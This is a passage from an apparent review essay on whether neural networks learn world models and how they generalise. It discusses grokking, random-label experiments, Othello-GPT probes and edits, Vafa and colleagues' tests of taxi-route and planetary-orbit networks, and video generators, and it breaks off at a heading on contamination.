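Where the assumptions hold, the two questions that Chollet separated overlap. An agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must contain a world model in the thin sense that its choices encode how the environment responds to actions. If a world model is defined more strictly, as a representation that tracks states and the rules by which they change, an agent could still succeed at these goals without one, or have one and fail. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could know its environment well but fail at goals because it plans badly, in which case their procedure may miss what it knows.

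This would only slightly weaken Chollet's position, since investigators using the theorem would still test behaviour and infer the model from it. But it would make his description of the world-model question as lofty harder to defend, because precise transition probabilities would let investigators predict which plans are likely to work in that environment.

The theorem is also narrower than Chollet's broad generalisation. It covers many goals, but all in one unchanging environment, whereas broad generalisation includes situations that nobody foresaw. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a companion result, which shows that agents that adapt to a large enough range of changes in their environment must have learnt an approximate causal model. Such a model takes more knowledge than an unchanging environment requires. Suppose a warning lamp in a workshop lights up whenever an engine overheats.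 If nothing in the workshop changes, an agent can manage by knowing that the two go together. If someone disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know that the heat causes the light and not the other way round.

One difficulty in applying the theorems to a language model is defining its environment. If the environment is the text itself, the state is everything written so far and each action adds a word. A growing text never returns to an earlier state, so the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other fails, and bets on repeated visits to the same state make no sense. If the environment is the world that the text describes, the model observes only part of it, a problem that Cifuentes's extension helps with. Another difficulty is that the theorems recover the agent's world model by changing an explicitly stated task and observing the response. *What Must Generalist Agents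 Remember?* (2026) does not assume a stated task and considers agents that observe only their own history, so any knowledge of the world has to be in their memory.

The regret bound is a bigger obstacle, because nobody has shown that any language model meets one over all goals up to a given depth. If the model always fails at even one goal where another agent could succeed, *δ* rises to 1 and the error bound becomes infinite. Predicting text well doesn't guarantee a regret bound, because models that predict equally well may behave differently on rare prompts, as Reizinger and colleagues showed, and the theorem's goals hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

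The exception for short-sighted agents does not prove that language models have no world model, even though they learn to predict only the next word. The exception concerns what investigators can infer from choices between actions. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word, which is much more informative than a choice, and predicting a word well may require information about events much earlier or later in the text.

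Some language models now act as agents, for instance by filling in forms on websites, which is closer to the theorem's setting. A shopping site with a few dozen pages has a manageable number of states, and a user can usually get back to the start. Researchers could test such an agent on the steps that matter, as Lu and colleagues propose. They could not use what they learnt about its model of that site to predict how it would do on another.

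## Training experiments in which networks memorise and generalise

When researchers choose every example a network trains on, they know which answers it could have memorised. They can then watch for when it starts to succeed on examples outside the training set.

### Networks that fitted random labels

CIFAR10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including ships, frogs and horses. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on it, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again from scratch. One ship might now be labelled "frog" and another "horse", so the networks could learn the labels only by memorising which one went with each photograph.

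One of the networks, with about 1.65 million parameters, matched every training label in both runs. On new photographs it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing. Random labels slowed training only by a small factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reproduced 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels.

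Both runs used the same network, at the same size, and the same training method, so none of these can explain by itself why only one run led to generalisation. This ruled out the leading explanations of the time. Capacity bounds require that a network can represent only a limited range of rules, and a network that fits random labels has no useful limit of that kind. Another explanation was uniform stability, which means that swapping one training example hardly changes what the training method produces. This property doesn't depend on the labels, so it would have been the same in both runs.

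Engineers also try to stop networks from fitting chance patterns in their data. One method is weight decay, which pulls all the settings towards zero during training. Accuracy on new photographs rose to 89.05 per cent with weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the training photographs, but the network generalised well without either.

The experiment shows that the network could have stored all the true labels, but not that it did. A network that had only stored the labels would have scored about 10 per cent on the new photographs, whereas this one scored 85.75 per cent. That score is evidence only of local generalisation, because the new photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs.

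*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labelled pictures and then on new pictures with real labels. The earlier training sometimes helped, so the networks must have learned something about pictures in general. Sometimes it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

Ten years after Zhang's experiment, researchers still disagree about why networks generalise. A popular answer is that many settings fit the training data and training favours the simple ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this answer draws its support from capacity bounds, which give better guarantees to a learner with a simpler range of possible rules. In the newer accounts, simplicity is instead a property of an individual network, such as having small settings, and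 no theorem connects that property with success on new cases. Simpler networks may still generalise better, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to describe a trade-off in which a model that can represent only a few rules misses real patterns, one that can represent very many fits accidents in its sample, and the error on new cases is lowest somewhere in between. In 2018 and 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Preetum Nakkiran and their colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which the error on new cases rises as models grow beyond that point, peaks roughly where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again.

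The usual explanation for the peak in test error is that hardly any parameter settings fit all the examples at that model size, so training ends at one that fits, however irregular the resulting function. A larger model can fit the examples in many ways, and training tends to end at a smoother one. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will generalise, especially if it is large.

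### Grokking

Error can also fall twice while a single network trains, and the second fall can come very late. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in small transformers that learnt arithmetic modulo 97. This works like a clock with 97 hours, on which 0 follows 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. Division reverses multiplication, so 5 ÷ 2 = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 97 + 5. Each number was a separate symbol, and nothing in the symbols indicated that 51 comes after 50.

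There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 steps, each a single adjustment of its settings. On the other half it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to come close to a perfect score. Power and colleagues called this "grokking". Someone who tested the network after 50,000 steps would have concluded that it had only memorised the divisions it trained on, but with more training on the same data it learned to do the others.

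The delay before the network generalised depended on the amount of training data. In a task about rearranging five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, taking away 1 per cent made the typical time to generalise 40 to 50 per cent longer. With plenty of data there was little delay. For one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

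### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learnt. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. To add *a* and *b*, the finished network does the following:

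1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, each unit is *k*/113 of a full turn, which is an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using the rules cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
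3. For each possible answer *c* from 0 to 112, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the results from all the circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 goes round the circle 12 times and ends 44/113 of the way round. The number 50 goes round 6 times and ends at 22/113, so the sum is at 66/113. The answer 37 also ends at 66/113, so the cosine of the difference between the two angles is 1. Whole turns don't change the final position, so the network never has to subtract 113.

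In practice, one circle is not enough to separate the correct answer, 37, clearly from the wrong ones. The wrong answer 45 ends at 65/113, next to the correct position, and its cosine is 0.998. But at frequency 35, the numbers 37 and 45 are almost opposite, and the cosine for 45 is −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the cosines add up to 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed individual frequencies from the network's output. Its predictions became much worse when they removed any of the five. When they removed everything else, the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the network uses the circles to produce its answers.

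### What changed before the test score did

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. For about 1,400 epochs, it memorised the training sums without using the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies damaged its answers to the training sums more and more. The network was therefore switching to the circle method even for sums it had already memorised, yet its performance on new sums barely changed.

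Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, which needed larger weights than the circle method, and the test score rose sharply. Until then, the memorised solution had presumably been interfering with the answers to new sums.

A test at epoch 9,000 would have correctly measured what the network could do at that point, but would not have shown that it was about to generalise. Measurements inside the network did reveal the change, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after analysing the trained network. Even then, they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, says that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

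The survey also describes a 2023 explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism and a generalising one compete. The memorising mechanism grows with every example it has to store, while the generalising one stays the same size, so with enough data weight decay favours generalising. Varma's group also predicted, and confirmed, that a network that had generalised would return to memorising if they trained it further on too little data.

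By Chollet's standards, the network that learnt to add on circles achieved very little, because it generalises only locally. It found a real rule, and researchers know in unusual detail how that rule works, but the network can add only the 113 numbers for which it has symbols.

### Doubts about grokking as a model of large systems

The long delay in grokking depends partly on how researchers set up the experiments. Power and colleagues saw it most clearly when the network had barely enough data to generalise. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. According to the survey, they did both by controlling the size of the network's settings at the start of training.

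*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found grokking in methods simpler than neural networks, including linear regression, and showed that adding irrelevant information to the data could cause it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have seen grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks.

The cause of grokking isn't settled, even in arithmetic. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or a similar measure, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their best-known run, on division.

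Large language models also train under very different conditions. Nanda's network had seen each training sum about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas developers of large models often limit training to one or two passes through the data. Some studies report grokking in large models, including a 2025 paper by Ziyue Li and colleagues on the initial training of language models. The arithmetic experiments show that a network can go from memorising to generalising in this way, but they don't show how often large models do.

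### Generalising from facts learnt by rote

Newer experiments take language models that have already been trained and teach them facts that can't have been in their training data. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. One was that Gene Finley's mother is called Cody Ross. In the first stage, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the facts 20 times, with each fact written only as a name, a meaningless symbol and another name. When they then asked about the facts in ordinary language, the model answered correctly 36 per cent of the time.

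In the second stage, the model made one pass through 50 of the facts for each relation, with a single ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Its accuracy on ten unseen wordings rose to 76 per cent. With ten wordings in the second stage instead of one, it reached 91 per cent. The model also applied the new wording to the 50 facts left out of the second stage, and the probability it gave to the right answer for those facts rose from 0.18 to 0.79. With unfamiliar wordings, the probability rose only from 0 to 0.17.

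More rote learning in the first stage led to better results after the second. The table gives the figures for facts about authors when the second stage used 50 facts and one wording.

| Passes of rote learning | Facts recited correctly | Correct on new wordings after stage two | Probability of the right answer on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
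| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

After six passes the model could already recite every fact, but further repetition still helped it answer new questions. This is evidence against the idea that extra repetition only makes a model more rigid. The generalisation is modest, though, because every answer is a fact that the model has stored.

The model did much worse when it had to do more with the facts. After training on reversed versions of some facts, it got 26 per cent of reverse questions about the others right, such as who someone's child is. When a question combined two facts, for example about someone's mother and where a person studied, its accuracy was 14 per cent both without rote learning and after 15 passes, but 36 per cent after 20, so the evidence of a benefit comes from a single result. When the researchers put both facts in the prompt, it got 95 per cent right.

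Models can also generalise things that are false. Wu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts of the form "A is the mother of B" and then trained it on statements that, in 50 of these pairs, the mother was abusing the child. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still correctly answering questions about the original facts.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues studied how language models combine facts in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026). They trained six models, with one to eight billion parameters, on facts from a biomedical database and an academic database. Before this training, the models could answer at most about 6 per cent of questions about the facts.

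In one example, a model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and, separately, that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It is then asked which drug targets the protein expressed in the embryo. The models recited between 97 and nearly 100 per cent of the individual facts, but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of these chained questions correctly. They correctly answered 77 to 98 per cent of questions about what two facts had in common, such as one protein that carries two drugs. For these questions, the right answer was often the one they had memorised for each fact.

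Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap, and it appears in timing as well as accuracy. In the first version of the study, models took an average of 2.4 passes to memorise facts and 7.9 to use them in chained questions, counting only cases in which they eventually succeeded.

The researchers suspected that the models stored the facts in layers where the models couldn't use them for reasoning. To test this, they copied the activations for the first item in a question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another, which added no new information, and then let the model continue running. For a model with seven billion parameters, accuracy on chained questions about the biomedical facts rose from 12.4 to 50.4 per cent. Copying activations from an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4 per cent. Copying worked best from early or late layers into the middle ones.

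The 50.4 per cent figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. With two fixed pairs of layers, accuracy was 40.9 per cent. So the model sometimes failed even though it contained the information it needed. But about half of the failures remained even with the best choice of layers, and misplaced storage may not explain those.

The models may have got stuck because training only corrects errors. Once a model recites a fact perfectly, there's almost nothing left to correct, so training does little to make the fact available to other layers. Dai and colleagues therefore added a training goal that made the middle layers represent an item more like the later layers did. This improved accuracy on chained questions in all four models they tested and nearly doubled it in one model family.

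Asking the seven-billion-parameter model to reason step by step also helped, raising its accuracy to 39.0 per cent. Smaller models benefited less, so the gap may matter less in large models that write out their reasoning. But the same instruction cut the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about what two facts have in common from 77.4 to 39.8 per cent.

### One behaviour at a time

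Memorisation and generalisation can coexist in one network even after training has finished. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, but still did better than chance on new photographs as long as some of the labels were true. Such a network might recognise most new ships but still call one ship from its training data a frog, because it has memorised that ship's wrong label.

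Image generators can also both memorise and generalise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* trained generators on collections of different sizes. With few training pictures, the generators mostly reproduced them. With more, they produced a mix of copies and new pictures, and with many, they produced mostly new ones. Around this transition, they also produced pictures that matched no training example but kept recurring, as if the generators had stored them. Larger generators needed more training pictures to make the transition, because they could store more.

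The question of whether systems like these have memorised or understood something often has no single answer. A model might recite the fact about mecasermin and answer a reworded question about it, but fail to combine it with another fact, so it's better to ask about one behaviour at a time.

Whether a network appears to memorise or generalise can also depend on when in training someone tests it, as it did for the network that learnt division. Generalisation can build on memorisation, since the model that had memorised its facts most thoroughly was also the best at answering new questions about them.

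Chollet's criterion, by contrast, rates whole systems, so researchers would need results from many tasks before they could call a system broad or narrow.

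## Experiments that test one network for a world model and for generalisation

A few experiments test the same network for both a world model and generalisation, so they can show whether a network can have one without the other. They use worlds small enough that researchers know the exact state at every moment, such as a game board, a street map or a set of planets.

### A network that keeps track of a board

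In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the position, but finding the colour of a particular disc requires following all the flips.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares and learnt to predict the next square. The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares are adjacent. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

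Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. To test whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that excluded one of these openings, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the training data may have included some of the test positions, but it did not include the test sequences.

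The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

Neel Nanda and his colleagues found that linear probes do work when they are trained to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty" (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). These probes labelled more than 99 per cent of squares correctly. The network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, so the same internal signal means black on one turn and white on the next.

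To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, then let the network continue. For each position, they counted the legal moves on the edited board that the network missed and the illegal ones it included. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 of these mistakes. The average would have been 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same.

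They repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the average was even lower, at 0.06. No training game could have contained these positions. The part of the network that works out legal moves from a board therefore generalises beyond the training distribution, at least when researchers insert the board into the network themselves.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

A list of moves determines the board, so the activations could contain all the information about the board even if the network hasn't worked out the board itself. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains that the nonlinear probes didn't convince her because the activations might have held only a compressed list of moves, and the probe, which trains on the correct boards, might have learnt to follow the flips itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the same doubt.

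A linear probe is too simple to do that. Nanda's result made Mitchell reconsider, and she was even more impressed after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

Even a good score can be hard to interpret. At 99.5 per cent accuracy per square, the figure Mitchell gives, a probe would get all 64 squares right only about 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The floor is how well someone could predict the answer from a simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the whole input. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

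(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. A probe for the total weight scored 0.64 on familiar data, where the floor was 0.01 and the ceiling 0.82. On data of a different kind it scored 0.40, with a floor of 0.09 and a ceiling of 0.47. The probe therefore covered 78 per cent of the distance from floor to ceiling on the familiar data and 82 per cent on the other data. Its score fell because the new data contained less information, rather than because the network's representation got worse. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the one about Othello. Some held up against a floor based on the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

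A probe that passes such checks shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are important because they test whether the network uses that information. Neither method shows how the network computes the board, or whether it could use the board for anything else.

### One board from many local rules

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme with Nanda studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board. They found units that follow very specific rules. One unit's rule is that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule gives the wrong answer if B4 holds one of the player's own discs, and later layers then have to correct it. It also applies only to those squares, although the same pattern can occur all over the board. The students concluded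 that the network probably adds up many such rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics".

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically by trying to predict each unit's activity from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the answers accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced units with the rules found for them.

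They also switched off the units that should recognise one particular way of making a move legal. With squares near the centre excluded, switching off these units nearly eliminated the move from the network's predictions in 7.7 per cent of the cases where they should have mattered, compared with 0.8 per cent of cases where the move was legal for another reason. The effect is specific but small, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one that tracks flips across the whole board and doesn't fit their rules.

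Even given these findings, Othello-GPT has a world model if that means a representation that tracks states and the rules by which they change. The network uses local rules to build a representation of the board, which it then uses to choose moves, though it needs a great many rules where a person needs one. Freeborn uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learnt a hidden model of its game, and his idea of fractured understanding describes the network well.

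The network's design may be partly responsible. A person following a game can update the board after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has eight layers to work out each position, and it can't feed a finished board back into its early layers when the next move arrives.

The local rules limit how the network could use its knowledge. Mitchell points out that it couldn't easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board. Someone who knows the rule for trapping discs could play on the larger board straight away, but a rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't cover the squares in a new row.

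### Testing for a map without looking inside

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer a world model from a network's outputs alone. Their method works for any world that is a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each possible move.

For example, suppose someone starts on square 1 of a four-square corridor and can step left (L) or right (R) unless a wall is in the way.

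| Square | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wall | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | Wall |

A network sees lists of steps and learns to predict which steps are possible next. Squares 2 and 3 both allow L and R, so its prediction of the next step can't reveal whether it tells them apart. Two steps are enough, because LL is possible from square 3 but runs into the wall from square 2. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, guarantees that some sequence of moves will separate any two states, as long as the automaton has no redundant ones. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

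- **Compression.** The lists R and RRL both end on square 2, so the network should allow exactly the same continuations after each. If it allows RR after one and not after the other, it fails.
- **Distinction.** The list R ends on square 2 and RR ends on square 3. The network should therefore allow LL after RR but not after R.

A network that always allows both steps passes the compression test, because it treats all lists alike, but it fails the distinction test. In a corridor of 1,000 squares, it would allow an impossible step on only two of them, so it would look almost perfect if tested one step at a time. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that gets every next step right must have the whole map right, but this network gets nearly every step right without representing any of the map.

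### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of real taxi rides to train networks on directions through Manhattan. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learnt from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learnt from 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers had altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third learnt from 91 million random walks.

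All three did well on new pairs of start and destination. At least 96 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the first network were the shortest possible. Then the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving some way to reach the destination. (Quanta Magazine's description, that they blocked one per cent of the streets, is a simplification.)

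| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction test (true differences found) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance per turn | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance per turn | 0% | 0% | 97% |

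The training examples for the first network averaged about 40 symbols, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of routes would include one. To drop from 99 to 69 per cent, the network must have failed on nearly all of those routes.

Yet a probe could identify its current intersection 91 per cent of the time, so good probe results don't guarantee that a network will perform well when conditions change.

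The training data may explain why the networks differ. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the first network had no examples of recovering from one. Random walks go everywhere, so detours resemble the data that the random-walk network trained on. Its success with detours may therefore be local generalisation.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. The random-walk network's map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as this network made them. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

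The compression score warrants more caution. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations for each pair of lists and fail the pair if they find a single disagreement. If each continuation has 50 turns, a network that disagrees with itself once in 2,000 turns will fail about half of the pairs. The score also depends on how probable the network must consider a turn for it to count as "allowed". The main results use a threshold of 1 per cent. With a threshold of 0.01 per cent, the random-walk network scored 79 per cent for compression and 97 per cent for distinction. Its map is still incorrect, but much closer to correct than the main results suggest.

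The training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the network that learnt from random games and another that Li's group trained on about 110,000 championship games. The first scored 98 per cent for compression and 100 per cent for distinction, and it almost always finished a legal game even when the researchers replaced half of its moves. The championship network scored 0 and 27 per cent, and it finished a legal game only 5 per cent of the time when they replaced one move in ten. Expert players avoid most positions, so their games give little evidence of which moves are legal in those positions.

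Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated the two sets consistently only 21 per cent of the time.

### What a network learns from planetary orbits

Newton's laws went beyond Kepler's ellipses because people could also use them to calculate other things, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would go beyond predicting orbits in the same way. They trained it on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

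They then gave the network new tasks with little data and examined its answers for cases the data didn't cover. If it had learnt Newtonian mechanics, it should give similar answers for planets with similar masses, positions and velocities, because in Newton's theory these determine everything else. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

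One of the tasks was to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so distance made no difference at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

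So the network did not use any single law on a new task. But the strange formulas shouldn't be taken literally, because a program that searches for formulas always returns one, and it tends to return things like nested cosines when no simple formula fits.

The force task may also have been unfair. A light planet's path round a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on it does. The planet's mass also affects how far the sun moves, but positions in the training data were rounded to about 0.014 of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. The comparison model received the masses directly. In Garg's terms, the ceiling for a network given only positions may have been well below 1. But missing information about mass doesn't explain why the network gave different answers for very similar states.

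*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) suggests that the result also depends on how many past positions a network is given. Under Newton's laws, a planet's last two positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time steps are small. Transformers given only the most recent positions learnt to calculate forces and use them to predict the planet's motion. Those given a long history used Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to all the earlier points and continuing the curve. Both methods can predict orbits, so accurate prediction doesn't reveal which one a network has learnt. The finding also means the failure in the 2025 study isn't a general limit on transformers.

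Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on five types of Othello network. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board got the same label. The transformer and an untrained copy of it both scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The transformer scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, while the untrained copy scored 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had apparently not taught the transformer to rely on the board in a new task.

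Instead, the networks tended to treat boards that allowed the same next moves as alike. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves, so it had kept as much of the board as its original task required. This is compatible with the results of Nanda's probes, because a network can represent the board accurately without relying on that representation when it learns a new task.

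### Video generators and the laws of motion

In November 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained the generators on simulated videos of simple moving objects, so they knew which laws applied and which cases the training data included. The generators were nearly perfect within the training distribution but failed outside it.

When the generators failed, they copied the nearest training case, where nearness depended most on colour, then size, then velocity and finally shape. If all the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue, a generator given a blue ball would probably turn it into a blue square. This order doesn't reflect physics, since colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

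The errors resemble particular training cases, which is better evidence of dependence on stored examples than low scores alone would be. But this evidence comes from outputs, so it doesn't rule out that a generator also represents velocity or position internally.

Physics-IQ is a less controlled test of generators trained on real videos. A generator receives the beginning of a video and has to continue it. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* concludes that generators may be able to learn some principles just by watching, "but significant challenges remain". A generator could also succeed because its training data contained similar clips.

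*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), a survey that covers more recent generators such as Sora and Veo, points out a further difficulty. If someone requests a falling apple and the apple falls, the generator may have modelled the scene or may just have followed the request.

*World Models* (June 2026) concludes that current generators have learnt regularities that correlate with physics, such as that objects usually fall, but don't enforce physical laws. Enforcing them is a high standard, since people can catch a ball without enforcing Newton's laws in their heads. The survey leaves open whether a system can learn how the world works from videos alone or has to act on it.

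### Where the cases belong

Each of these networks performs one kind of task, so none of them generalises broadly in Chollet's sense, and the top row of the two-by-two table stays empty.

| | World model found | World model not found |
|---|---|---|
| Broad generalisation | None | None |
| Narrow generalisation | Othello-GPT (random games); the taxi networks, going by probes | The taxi networks, going by their outputs; the orbit network (Newtonian model); Kang's video generators |

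Othello-GPT is the clearest case of a world model without broad generalisation, because probes, edits and output tests all support the same conclusion. The taxi networks appear twice because a probe tests only whether the driver's location can be read from the network, while the output tests check whether the network correctly predicts what can follow from there. Similarly, nonlinear probes read about 90 per cent of board squares correctly from the championship Othello network, but it failed the output tests.

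The orbit network belongs on the right only if the question is about Newton's laws, since it may have had a good Kepler-like model of ellipses. Kang's evidence came from the video generators' outputs, so "not found" means only that their behaviour showed no sign of a general model.

### Does "incoherent" mean more than "wrong in places"?

Vafa and colleagues call the taxi networks' world models incoherent. But they define a correct world model entirely by its outputs, as one that allows every sequence possible in the real world and no others. A giant table of permitted turns would get a perfect score. On this definition, calling a network's world model incoherent means only that the network makes mistakes about certain sequences. Someone who accepts Chollet's criterion could list the places where the network generalises badly without mentioning world models.

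The other answer is that coherence concerns whether a network's mistakes are consistent with one another. Suppose a network's directions always assume a bridge that doesn't exist. Every route that needs the bridge will fail, but all the routes will be consistent with a single map, and an engineer could correct them all by removing the bridge from it. Another network might fail just as often because its routes contradict one another, leaving no single error to correct. The two networks generalise equally badly, but only the second is incoherent. The random-walk network, by contrast, handled most detours even though its map was incoherent.

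The second answer is more convincing, because researchers can measure the difference. Correct routes with random errors added produced a much better map than the network's own routes, even with the same error rate. Coherence may also help to predict performance on new tasks. Among the Othello networks in the 2025 study, those that relied more on the board when they learnt arbitrary labels also did better at new tasks, such as predicting which player had more discs.

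However, that evidence comes from only five types of network. Among the taxi networks, the one with the best map also performed best on detours, but its training data were far more varied, which could explain both results.

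## Tests of large models on altered problems and new tasks

Researchers chose the training data for the networks that learnt Othello or taxi routes, and they could search it. Outsiders usually can't check whether a question was in the training data of the language models that people use every day.

### Contamination

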